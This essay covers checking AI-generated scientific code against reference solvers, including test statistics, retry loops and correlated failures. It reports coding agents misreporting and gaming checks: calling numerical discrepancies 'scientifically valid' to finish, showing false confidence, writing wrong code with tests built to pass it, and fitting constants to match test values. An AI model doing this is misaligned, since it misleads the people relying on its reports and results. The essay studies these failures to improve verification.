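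The same experiment is easy to do by hand for the two spins. Here are eight possible faults and the errors they cause in the lowest energy for J = 1:

| Seeded fault | Error at h = 0.5 | Error at h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the field | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses the coupling | 0 | 0 |
| Uses J² in place of J | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out the field on the second spin | 0.2962 | 0.0037 |
| Leaves out the field on both spins | 0.4142 | 0.0050 |
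| Returns the second-lowest energy | 0.4142 | 0.0050 |
| Doubles the field | 0.8219 | 0.0148 |
| Leaves out the coupling | 0.4142 | 0.9050 |

The share of these faults that the comparison detects depends on both the tolerance and the field:

| Tolerance | Detected at h = 0.5 | Detected at h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| 0.01 | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 0.1 | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |

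In the weak field, tightening the tolerance helps a great deal, as Hook and Kelly would predict, but it never detects more than five faults. A test at J = 2 detects the sixth. Detecting the last two requires comparing the magnetization and Z₁Z₂ as well. The percentages apply only to this list of faults.

A detection score can hide this limit. If the program prints only the energy, no test can detect the two sign reversals, so they are left out of the total and the comparison would score 100% by detecting the other six. It helps to examine each undetected fault to see whether it would matter to the user.

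*Measuring the Checker* (2026) applies this approach to the official check in KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. One faulty program passed even though it returned only zeros. It was supposed to calculate a *softmax*, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. In a list of 10,000 numbers, the average fraction is 0.0001, so zero can be within an absolute tolerance. Some faults would pass any numerical comparison. For example, a program may write past the end of its array into memory that nothing else is using. The output is correct, but the same mistake could corrupt data in another run.

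Tests with seeded faults can also overstate how well a comparison detects the faults that remain at the end of a revision loop. Many seeded faults, such as leaving out the coupling, cause errors so large that the loop would remove them in the first few turns. Any faults left in a candidate that has passed are ones the comparison did not detect.

### Eight projects with coding agents

Real projects have produced similar cases. In July 2026 OpenAI published *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues on eight projects in which coding agents worked on scientific software. Most of the software is for analysing genetic data.

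| Project | What the agents did | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Moved a model of the immune system to a new neural-network library | Predictions close to the old version's in 315 cases |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrote STAR, which matches RNA fragments to a genome | Agreement with STAR on each fragment |
| RustQC | Combined 15 quality-control tools into one program | Same numbers as the original tools |
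| HelixForge | Built a faster tool for inserting known mutations into real genetic data | The requested mutations, and comparison with an older tool |
| hifiasm | Made a program that assembles genomes faster | Same order of the DNA fragments |
| cyvcf2 | Modernised how users install a library for genetic data | The existing tests |
| bayesm | Rewrote and extended a statistics package | Averages close to the original's |
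| HI.SIM | Made a simulator of DNA sequencing faster | Identical output, byte for byte |

The contributors wrote up their own projects after finishing them and had followed no common protocol, so the report is not a controlled experiment. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues checked the accounts for consistency but did not reproduce every result. Several of them work for OpenAI, which sells one of the agents. The report therefore cannot show how often agents leave faults in scientific code, but it is better evidence of what those faults look like, because the contributors had little reason to exaggerate the problems in their own projects.

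In seven of the eight projects, people designed the checks and decided whether the work had passed. The agents' own judgement was unreliable. OpenAI (2026) says in its summary of the report that agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. The contributor behind RustQC found that the agent would declare small numerical differences "scientifically valid" to finish the task.

#### An aligner that agreed on 99.8% of reads

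STAR is a widely used program that works out where in a genome each short fragment of RNA, called a *read*, came from. Its developers seemed to have stopped maintaining it, so a group of bioinformaticians used Claude Code to rewrite its more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ in Rust. They compared the two programs on 10,000 yeast reads. For each read, they checked the position, how it lined up with the genome, the confidence of the match, the number of matching places and whether paired reads fitted together properly.

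The new program agreed with STAR on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired reads, after an adjustment for cases in which STAR picks at random between equally good matches. The group also tried the program inside a standard pipeline for RNA data, where it fed its output to other tools. This exposed more faults:

- It counted unmapped reads in the wrong categories.
- It added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average.
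- It left out some information about paired reads, which made later estimates of gene activity less accurate.

The five compared quantities included none of these, so even 100% agreement would not have revealed the faults. The extra 33 probably came from a file convention that stores each quality score as a text character whose code is the score plus 33.

Reaching 99.8% agreement had already required looking inside both programs. At about 90%, the agent got stuck because several faults overlapped. Correcting one made the overall result worse, and the agent kept undoing its corrections. The group then let it add debugging output to STAR and follow single reads through both programs until their intermediate results differed. One fault was a "greater than or equal to" where STAR uses "greater than". The two conditions differ only when the values are equal, so the mistake hardly ever showed in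 the output.

The remaining disagreement could also affect many reads in a large data set. RustQC's main test used a human data set of about 186 million reads. If the two programs disagreed as often there as they did on paired yeast reads, they would disagree on more than 200,000 reads.

#### A sampler with the right averages

The statistics package bayesm can estimate how much individual customers value a product's features. It draws many random values for each unknown parameter, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain the parameter is. Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho used GPT-5.2 to rewrite the package in Rust. Two correct programs will not produce the same draws, so Bai and Ho compared the averages. A parameter passed if its average was within a quarter of a standard deviation of the original package's average, and the basic rewrite passed every comparison they ran.

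The agents then added another way of drawing the values, *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. This is statisticians' name for the hybrid Monte Carlo method in the dispute over supercooled water. In tests with four and eight coefficients, no average was off by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the code contained two faults.

One fault made the program take small steps for parameters with a wide spread and large steps for those with a narrow one, the reverse of what it should do. All the parameters in those tests had about the same spread, so the program's automatic adjustment of the overall step size cancelled the mistake. The fault became obvious in another model, where one parameter had a spread about nine times wider than the others. The program barely moved along that parameter, and its draws never settled down.

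The other fault was in how the program calculated the path from one draw to the next. It biased a *covariance*, which describes how customers' preferences vary together. The comparison of averages did not include covariances. Bai and Ho found the fault with simulation-based calibration, which tests a sampler on data simulated from known parameter values.

A second extension, called HART, allows more complicated links between customers' characteristics and their preferences. For 946 bank customers, the predictions of the agents' version correlated at 0.991 with those of the original program. But the averages of 11 of the 14 coefficients differed from the original's by more than the accepted quarter of a standard deviation, and the coefficient of most interest was off by 1.2 standard deviations. The agents had used a single fixed number in place of a rule that adapts to each coefficient's scale.

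Correlation is a poor measure of agreement because it ignores differences in scale and constant shifts. If every number from the candidate were half the reference's number plus ten, the correlation would still be exactly 1. After Bai and Ho corrected all these faults, the new samplers passed both the comparison of averages and the calibration.

#### What the other checks left out

HelixForge shows that an established program can have the same problem. The contributors could confirm 99.7% of the mutations that the older tool, BamSurgeon, was asked to insert, but nearly every read it edited had a pattern in its mapping scores that made the artificial mutations easy to recognise. The new tool nearly eliminated this pattern. Requiring its mapping scores to match BamSurgeon's would have preserved the defect.

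For hifiasm, the check covered the order of the DNA fragments in the assembled genome, with an allowed difference of 10⁻¹². Even with that small tolerance, a fault that changed some letters of the genome but left the fragments in order could pass.

The contributor who wrote rustar-aligner also used an agent to extend kuva, a plotting library. Tests could check the numbers behind a plot, but the agent approved plots with overlapping labels or a wrong axis, so the contributor inspected more than 900 plots by eye.

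#### Byte-identical output

HI.SIM had the strictest target. The agent could change the program only in ways that left every byte of the output the same, so nobody had to choose a tolerance, and the comparison could not leave out an output field. The agent cut the running time by 31% over four test cases with almost no human help. To produce identical output, a simulator's new code must also use the same random numbers in the same order, which is realistic when an agent makes small changes to an existing program.

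In a full rewrite, parts of the program can sometimes match the original exactly. The index that rustar-aligner uses to search the genome matched STAR's byte for byte, although the final results did not quite match. An exact match at that stage lets a developer look for the remaining faults in later stages of the calculation.

Byte-identical output shows agreement only on the inputs that someone tested, and it preserves any faults in the original. The comparison also depends on a valid test. In a third project by the same contributor, a data-compression library called svb, the output had to be byte-compatible with existing files. The agent repeatedly wrote simplified methods that were wrong, along with plausible tests that those methods passed. The contributor caught the errors by reading the code after each round of changes.

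## How much a series of passes proves

A candidate that matches its reference on one input may still fail on the next. People who test safety-critical software have long had a short calculation for how much a run of passes shows about untested inputs, but it depends on assumptions that a loop like Q-SAGE's usually breaks.

### From passes to a failure rate

Suppose a candidate fails on a fraction f of the inputs its users will give it, and a tester draws N of those inputs at random. The chance that it passes every test is

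(1 − f)ᴺ

If f is large, a long run of passes is unlikely. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the usual 95% confidence limit:

f < 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a program passes all N independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/N when N is more than about 30. Four passes are compatible with a program that gets half its answers wrong.

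The 95% means that a program whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass all N tests at most one time in twenty. It is not the chance that a particular program is good, which also depends on how often the model writes bad programs.

In Baresi and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote each program for one instance of a problem, and the verifier compared it with the reference on that instance alone, so N is 1 for each program. They used four instances per family, but each instance had its own program, so passes on all four can't be counted as four passes for a single program.

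The calculation makes three assumptions. First, each pass or fail result is correct. If the reference is wrong, f is only the rate at which the code disagrees with it. Second, the tester draws the inputs independently and with the same frequencies as in real use. Third, the code is final before the tester draws the inputs.

The two-spin example shows how much the second assumption matters. With J = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a program that ignores the field h passes only when h is below about 0.07. If its users' fields are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the program fails on 93% of them, and one random test will very likely expose it. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, it fails on 29% and has a one in four chance of passing four random tests. A tester who draws fields only between 0 and 0.07 would see no failures, however many tests they ran.

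### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied the same reasoning to software such as aircraft controls. Regulators may want a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. To see one failure at that rate, a tester would have to run the software for about 1.1 million years, or run 10,000 copies for 114 years. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) is a little more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that the measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

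Scientific code seldom needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Software that runs less often also needs proportionally less testing. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only 16 days of testing. A researcher who can accept one wrong answer in a hundred needs 299 passes, which take an afternoon if the reference solver is fast.

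A physicist might object that the limit is far too pessimistic. A program that leaves out a term or gets a factor wrong is usually wrong nearly everywhere, so matching four digits at one ordinary input already rules out most mistakes. This is true of the big mistakes, but the ones that remain tend to be rare. Butler and Finelli reprint data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who removed the bugs from a program one at a time and recorded how often it failed:

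| Stage of debugging | Failures per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.08% |

One test would almost certainly have revealed an error at the first stage. Four random tests would have revealed one about a third of the time at the second stage and about 1% of the time at the third. At the last stage, the tester would have needed about 1,300 inputs on average to see a failure. A few passes are therefore good evidence against gross errors but almost none against errors that affect one input in a hundred.

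### Tests on small systems, use on large ones

Testers can rarely use a representative sample of real inputs, because the reference solver cannot handle many of the inputs that matter. People write new code mostly for problems that existing code solves slowly or not at all. Baresi and colleagues tested only small problems for this reason, and they warn that their results may not carry over to larger ones. Such tests sample only the easy cases, so adding more inputs of the same kind still leaves the hard cases untested.

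Some faults cannot appear in small cases at all. Suppose the spins form a row and each is coupled to its neighbour with strength J and to the spin two places away with strength K:

H = −J Σ ZᵢZᵢ₊₁ − K Σ ZᵢZᵢ₊₂ − h Σ Xᵢ

In a row of two spins, no spin has another two places away. The sum with K in it is empty, and whatever mistake the candidate makes there has no effect. With J = 1, h = 0.5 and K = 0.5, the lowest energies are:

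| Program | Two spins | Three spins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.4142 | −2.7913 |
| Leaves out K | −1.4142 | −2.4032 |
| Reverses the sign of K | −1.4142 | −2.1451 |

With two spins, no choice of J, K or h would expose either fault, and neither would comparing the magnetization or any other quantity. Adding a third spin exposes both. The table for three spins has only eight rows, so the test takes almost no computation, but someone has to notice that it is needed.

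Programs that model electrons can contain a similar fault. When an electron hops between two sites that are not adjacent in the program's numbering, the sign of the hopping term depends on how many electrons occupy the sites in between. A program that omits this sign is still correct for a two-site system, because there are no sites in between.

A developer can guard against such faults by listing every term and branch in the code and finding the smallest input that uses each one. Other problems grow gradually with size. An iterative method may need more steps, or a search for the lowest energy may get stuck more often. To detect these, the developer can compare the two programs at several sizes, up to the largest the reference can handle. If the difference stays flat from 4 spins to 20, the result for 24 is fairly safe. If it doubles every few spins, the candidate may pass every test the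 reference can handle and still be useless at 50. The claim about larger systems rests on the trend and on an understanding of the method, because the formula for N passes does not apply to untested sizes.

### A quantum computer beyond the range of exact checks

In June 2023, IBM researchers and their collaborators had to make an argument of this kind in *Evidence for the utility of quantum computing before fault tolerance* (Kim, Eddins et al., 2023). They used a processor with 127 quantum bits, or *qubits*, to simulate how spins in a transverse field change over time. Here the quantum computer was the candidate, and the problem of checking it was the same, although the errors in question came from noisy hardware rather than faulty code.

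In each step of the simulation, the processor rotates every qubit by an angle that represents the strength of the field, then couples neighbouring qubits. The longest runs had 20 steps and 2,880 two-qubit operations. To reduce the effect of noise, the team ran the circuit at several levels of added noise and extrapolated the results to zero noise.

Kim and colleagues could check the processor's results exactly in two situations. The first was at an angle of zero or a right angle, where the circuit belongs to a class that ordinary computers can simulate at any size. The second was at angles in between, where they could calculate exact values for certain quantities after five steps, because only some of the qubits could have influenced each quantity by then. The hardest of these quantities was a product of measurements on 17 qubits, which 68 qubits could influence. The processor's results agreed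 well with the exact values in both situations.

The team then added the equivalent of a sixth step to the five-step circuit. They also ran 20 steps and measured a single qubit that all 127 could influence. For these runs they had exact values only at the two special angles, where the processor still gave the right answer. The standard classical approximations they tried became inaccurate as the angle grew. They concluded that the processor was producing reliable results at a scale beyond brute-force classical computation.

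Classical methods caught up within weeks. Tindall, Fishman and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's Eagle kicked Ising experiment*, used a *tensor network*, which stores a quantum state approximately as many small tables, linked in this case in the same pattern as the qubits on the chip. For the checkable five-step circuits, a laptop computed the average magnetization in under ten seconds, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁴. The harder quantities took under four minutes, and the results were orders of magnitude more accurate than the processor's. Exact values for the six-step case were also available by then, and the laptop's results were within 0.0001 of them. Patra (2023), in *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's largest quantum processors*, extended the simulation to 433 and 1,121 qubits and to durations about eight times longer.

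The 20-step case was harder to settle. A follow-up to the IBM experiment, *Classical benchmarking of zero noise extrapolation beyond the exactly-verifiable regime* (2023), found that the classical methods differed from one another by up to 20%, about the size of the experiment's error bars. Tindall and colleagues' results and the processor's both matched the exact values at the special angles, so those checks could not show which to believe at the angles in between. In October 2026, *CT-bMPS* still used another group's approximate results as its reference for the 20-step circuit.

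*A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) lists the experiment under the heading "A quickly refuted quantum simulation by IBM". The later work refuted the idea that classical computers could not keep up, but it did not show that the processor's numbers were wrong where exact checks had been possible. The passes at five steps gave some support to the 20-step numbers, since the hardware and the noise correction were the same, but errors can build up much more in a circuit four times as long.

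Tindall and colleagues had a better argument for trusting their method outside the checked range. They compared it with exact results on small pieces of the chip's layout for up to 20 steps, and found that its accuracy improved as the pieces got larger. They also knew why. The method treats the network as if it had no loops, and they could estimate the resulting error even on large layouts where they had no exact answer. They also ran a second classical method that estimates its own error. The two methods agreed closely where that error was small and disagreed more as it grew. None of this proves that the 20-step values are correct, but a measured trend and an error estimate at the full size are much stronger grounds for extrapolation than a series of passes at a smaller size.

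### What a pass means after several attempts

So far the candidate has been a single program. A loop with retries produces several and keeps the first that passes. Suppose each attempt is correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability q. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the model tries again. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

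p/(p + q)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, because every attempt has the same ratio of right to wrong acceptances. Retries do make it more likely that something will be accepted. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending up with a correct program after N attempts is

p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ)

As N grows, this rises towards p/(p + q) and never exceeds it. The numbers below are illustrative. They keep q at 0.01 and vary only the difficulty of the task:

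| Chance that an attempt is correct (p) | Accepted programs that are correct | Chance of accepting a wrong program within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 6% |
| 0.03 | 75% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 10% |

With the same tolerance and the same rate of false acceptances, a pass is convincing on an easy task and close to worthless on a very hard one. For the same reason, a positive result from a good medical test is unreliable when the disease is rare. In the Q-SAGE study, first-attempt success ranged from about 30% on the Ising model to zero on Fermi-Hubbard, so a pass on Fermi-Hubbard probably deserves more suspicion. Nobody has measured q for those problems, so we can't say how much more.

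Real sets of tasks mix easy and hard ones, which makes late passes less reliable than early ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* using HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed each task's original tests, then ran those programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few tries, so a task that is still unsolved after several is probably hard.

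They also built a simple model of the process, with values based on the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It solves 58% of the tasks easily, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and has only a 13% chance on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Applying p/(p + q) to that mixture gives these results:

| Attempt on which the program first passes | Chance that it is correct |
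|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 38% |

A comparison with a reference solver should let through far fewer than a quarter of wrong programs, so its figures would be better, but they would still fall as the number of attempts grows. Anyone who keeps AI-written code should therefore record how many attempts it took. Stroebl and colleagues found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after at most five attempts, even if further attempts are free.

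#### Better models and subtler mistakes

The value of q depends on the model as well as the test, so a developer can't measure it once and reuse it for every model. Iyengar examined 17 models on the same set of tasks and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, a stronger one.

This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, because a strong model writes so few wrong programs. If, again for illustration, the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, then with the acceptance rates above, about 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

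The strong model's advantage can disappear on problems that are hard for it. If it is right only 10% of the time and the tests still accept 31% of its wrong programs, only about a quarter of its accepted programs are correct. The 31% comes from ordinary programming tests, not numerical comparisons, and may not hold on harder problems. Still, a check that worked well on last year's model may not work as well on a new one. A developer can test the check again by collecting some of the new model's wrong programs and counting how many the check accepts.

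### Code that fits its tests

The retry formula treats each attempt as independent, but in a loop with feedback, the model receives information about each failure and revises the program until it passes. The revisions may correct the fault, or they may make the program give the right answer only on the test inputs.

The candidate that treats the two spins as independent gives an energy of −1 − h² for J = 1 and fields up to 1. At h = 0.5 this is −1.25, and informed feedback gives the model the correct value, −1.4142. The proper repair is to allow entangled states, but the model can pass exactly with a quicker change, multiplying h² by 1.6569, which might look like a missing physical constant. If the tester adds a second input at h = 1, the model can add an h⁴ term and fit two coefficients instead of one.

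| Field h | Correct energy | One fitted number | Two fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.1180 | −1.1036 | −1.1101 |
| 0.5 | −1.4142 | −1.4142 | −1.4142 |
| 0.75 | −1.8028 | −1.9320 | −1.8334 |
| 1 | −2.2361 | −2.6569 | −2.2361 |
| 2 | −4.1231 | −7.6274 | +0.7883 |

With two fitted numbers, the program passes both tests with no error at all, is off by 0.03 halfway between them, and gives an energy of the wrong sign at h = 2. A formula with N adjustable numbers can usually match N reference values, and passes obtained like this say nothing about other inputs. The model need not intend to cheat. Scientists fit constants to data all the time, and an agent whose only instruction is to reduce the difference has no particular reason to prefer the honest repair. (A candidate that simply obtains the expected answer and prints it is a more extreme case.)

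Less obvious versions occur in ordinary code. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task in which the program should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted every number to a whole number. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the hidden ones.

Statisticians call this problem *adaptive data analysis*. The usual statistical guarantees assume that the analyst chooses a hypothesis before testing it on data. They no longer hold if the analyst changes the hypothesis after seeing the result and retests it on the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* (2015) using data with random labels, which no method could predict better than chance. An analyst who repeatedly consulted the same test data while choosing variables still produced a predictor that appeared to do much better than chance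 on that data.

The formula for N passes can show roughly how much the feedback costs. Suppose there are M programs, all fixed before the tester draws the inputs. The chance that at least one program with a failure rate of f or more passes all N tests is at most

M(1 − f)ᴺ

Setting a limit of 1% on the failure rate takes 299 passes for one program and 528 for ten, which is still practical. The same 528 passes are enough when a model writes the ten programs one after another and is told only "fail" each time, because it could have written them all in advance, each on the assumption that the previous ones had failed.

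Richer feedback increases the number of passes needed, because the next program can depend on the message. If each reply is one of 1,024 possible messages, then after nine replies the loop could have reached any of roughly 2⁹⁰ programs. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% for whichever program it reached, the tester would need about 6,500 passes. This is a worst case, and a model that makes sensible corrections will fit the tests much less closely than the calculation allows. The calculation also assumes that the model has no access to the test inputs. If the prompt gives the parameter values, as it does when the model writes a program for one particular instance, passes on those values put no limit on the failure rate for other values.

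Baresi and colleagues found no significant benefit from telling the model the expected value, so a developer may lose little by withholding it, and a pass will then be better evidence that the code is correct.

### Testing on inputs the loop has not used

The simplest remedy is to freeze the code after the last revision and run it once on held-out inputs, as in RSI-PDEbench. If the tester draws these inputs only after the code is frozen, the formula for N passes applies to them, however many revisions came before. Passes from the revision loop do not count towards N.

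Butler and Finelli make the same point about conventional debugging. If the developer can "resist the temptation" to correct the program after the last failure, the test results apply to the final version. Once someone changes the code in response to a failure, the earlier results apply to the previous version. The developer can still use the inputs that exposed the fault to check the repair, but those inputs are now part of the development set, so the final test needs new ones.

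New test data are hard to get in many fields, but a developer with a reference solver only has to choose new parameter values and run it again. For the two-spin example, a tester could draw 299 random pairs of J and h from the range the users care about, compute √(J² + 4h²) for each, and finish in under a second. If the frozen candidate passes them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of inputs in that range. A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs 473 inputs, and has to decide this before seeing the results.

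When the reference is slow and new inputs are scarce, Dwork and colleagues offer a way to reuse held-out data. The analyst may consult the data many times but learns something new only when the result there differs noticeably from the result on the development data, and then sees only a number with a little noise added. A loop could do something similar by reporting only that the candidate does worse on the held-out set, not on which inputs or by how much. The set still becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, but more slowly.

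Even a small held-out set can offset much of the effect of retries. On the hard task where p and q are both 0.01, half of the accepted programs are wrong. If each wrong program fails on 20% of inputs, its chance of passing ten held-out tests is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Correct programs pass all ten, so about 90% of the surviving programs are correct, up from 50%. If the wrong programs failed on only 1% of inputs, the same tests would catch fewer than one in ten of them, and the share of correct programs would hardly change.

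Random held-out inputs can miss special cases. A random draw of h between 0 and 1 will practically never give exactly 0, so the developer has to add such cases by hand. Held-out inputs, like the others, are also limited to sizes the reference solver can handle. If it can handle up to 20 spins, the 1% limit applies only to systems of up to 20 spins, and only if the tester drew inputs from that whole range.

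## When the candidate and its check are not independent

If the candidate and the reference make the same mistake, adding test inputs will not reveal it, because the two programs will agree on those inputs too. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that the candidate is correct when a shared mistake is more likely.

Suppose the candidate is wrong on a fraction a of inputs and the reference on a fraction b. Where the reference is right, the comparison catches any candidate error larger than the tolerance, so such an error can pass only where the reference is also wrong. If the two programs fail independently, this happens on at most a × b of the inputs. If their failures overlap as much as possible, the fraction can be as large as the smaller of a and b. For two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand, the upper limit is one in a million if the failures are independent and one in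 a thousand if they overlap completely.

For an error to go unnoticed, both programs must also give the same wrong output, and unrelated mistakes in numerical code rarely do that. In the two-spin example with J = 1 and h = 0.5, a program that leaves out the field on the second spin returns −1.1180, and one that treats the spins as independent returns −1.2500. Comparing these outputs would expose a fault even though neither is right. Two programs with the same fault are more dangerous because their wrong outputs can agree.

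### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Supporters of N-version programming used to argue that it made testing cheaper, because a team could write two versions, run both on many inputs, and assume that the output was correct whenever they agreed. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is the best-known test of this assumption.

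In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program took simulated radar readings, evaluated 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 true-or-false results. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project.

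The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more of them failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight failed at once. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, there would have been fewer than 130 such inputs. To test the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of joint failures, n the number of inputs and P the chance, assuming independence, that at least two programs fail on the same input. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. They got 100.51.

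Some pairs were much worse than the average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure. A tester who used program 20 to check program 8 would have noticed program 8's failures only where the two wrong outputs differed.

About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and many of these shared faults came from the geometry. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 0° or 180°. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that compilers and ordinary testing remove individual slips but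 leave shared misunderstandings. Revising code in a loop with a reference solver selects for shared faults even more strongly, because the comparison removes every visible fault except those the two programs share.

### The dispute, and a second experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students rejected the result. They said Knight and Leveson had measured a "casual programming process" by students, with too little testing and no proper rules for developing the versions. They pointed to their own study, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

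In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. They also pointed out that the UCLA study had published no failure rates, and argued that its 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the versions were hardly diverse.

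The reply gives only one side's account of the dispute. A similar experiment by a NASA group is better evidence than either side's arguments. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, written using a development method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published the results as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. John Kelly, one of the critics, was a co-author.

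One criticism matters more for testing than for aircraft. Mark Joseph, another former student, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the versions were wrong, even if their outputs differed. They were right to count it for an aircraft, where a computer that cannot produce a single answer has failed. But a test succeeds when two wrong answers differ, because the disagreement exposes a fault. Counts of joint failures therefore overstate how often a comparison would miss a wrong answer.

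Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Their average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and a majority vote of three programs cut this to 0.004%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still more than thirty times what it would be if the programs failed independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli added that, for the level of reliability aircraft need, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

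### Why separate work is not enough

Two programmers can make the same mistakes without ever having met. In 1985 Eckhardt and his colleague Larry Lee showed why with a simple model. For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on it. Two programs written separately then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

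average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If each input has some probability of making a separately written program fail, the probability that two such programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of that probability across inputs. If the failures were independent, the probability would be only the square. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

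Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky and half of all programs get them wrong, while every program gets the rest right. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but in this example they both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. The programmers here share only the problem. If they also share textbooks, habits or training data, the overlap can be larger.

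### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

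Most of the agents' programs were better than the students'. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, but the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

The main cause was that many programs calculated the wrong circle. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Testing this requires the smallest circle that contains the points, and these programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same for an acute triangle, so the mistake often has no effect. But for the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

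The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agent systems. The 21 imperfect programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This would result if 16 of the programs shared the same fault. If so, a tester who checked one of the 16 against a random program from the remaining 47 would have had about a one in three chance of picking one with the same fault.

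Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful. They formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote, which cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. A vote cannot remove a fault that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

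### How often do models make the same mistake?

The launch program is a single task, so it could be unusual. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 contest-style programming problems in five languages. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, and their failures are independent, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should share 0.9 failures. The programs shared significantly more failures than this in 65.9% of the pairs, and in 71.8% on edge cases.

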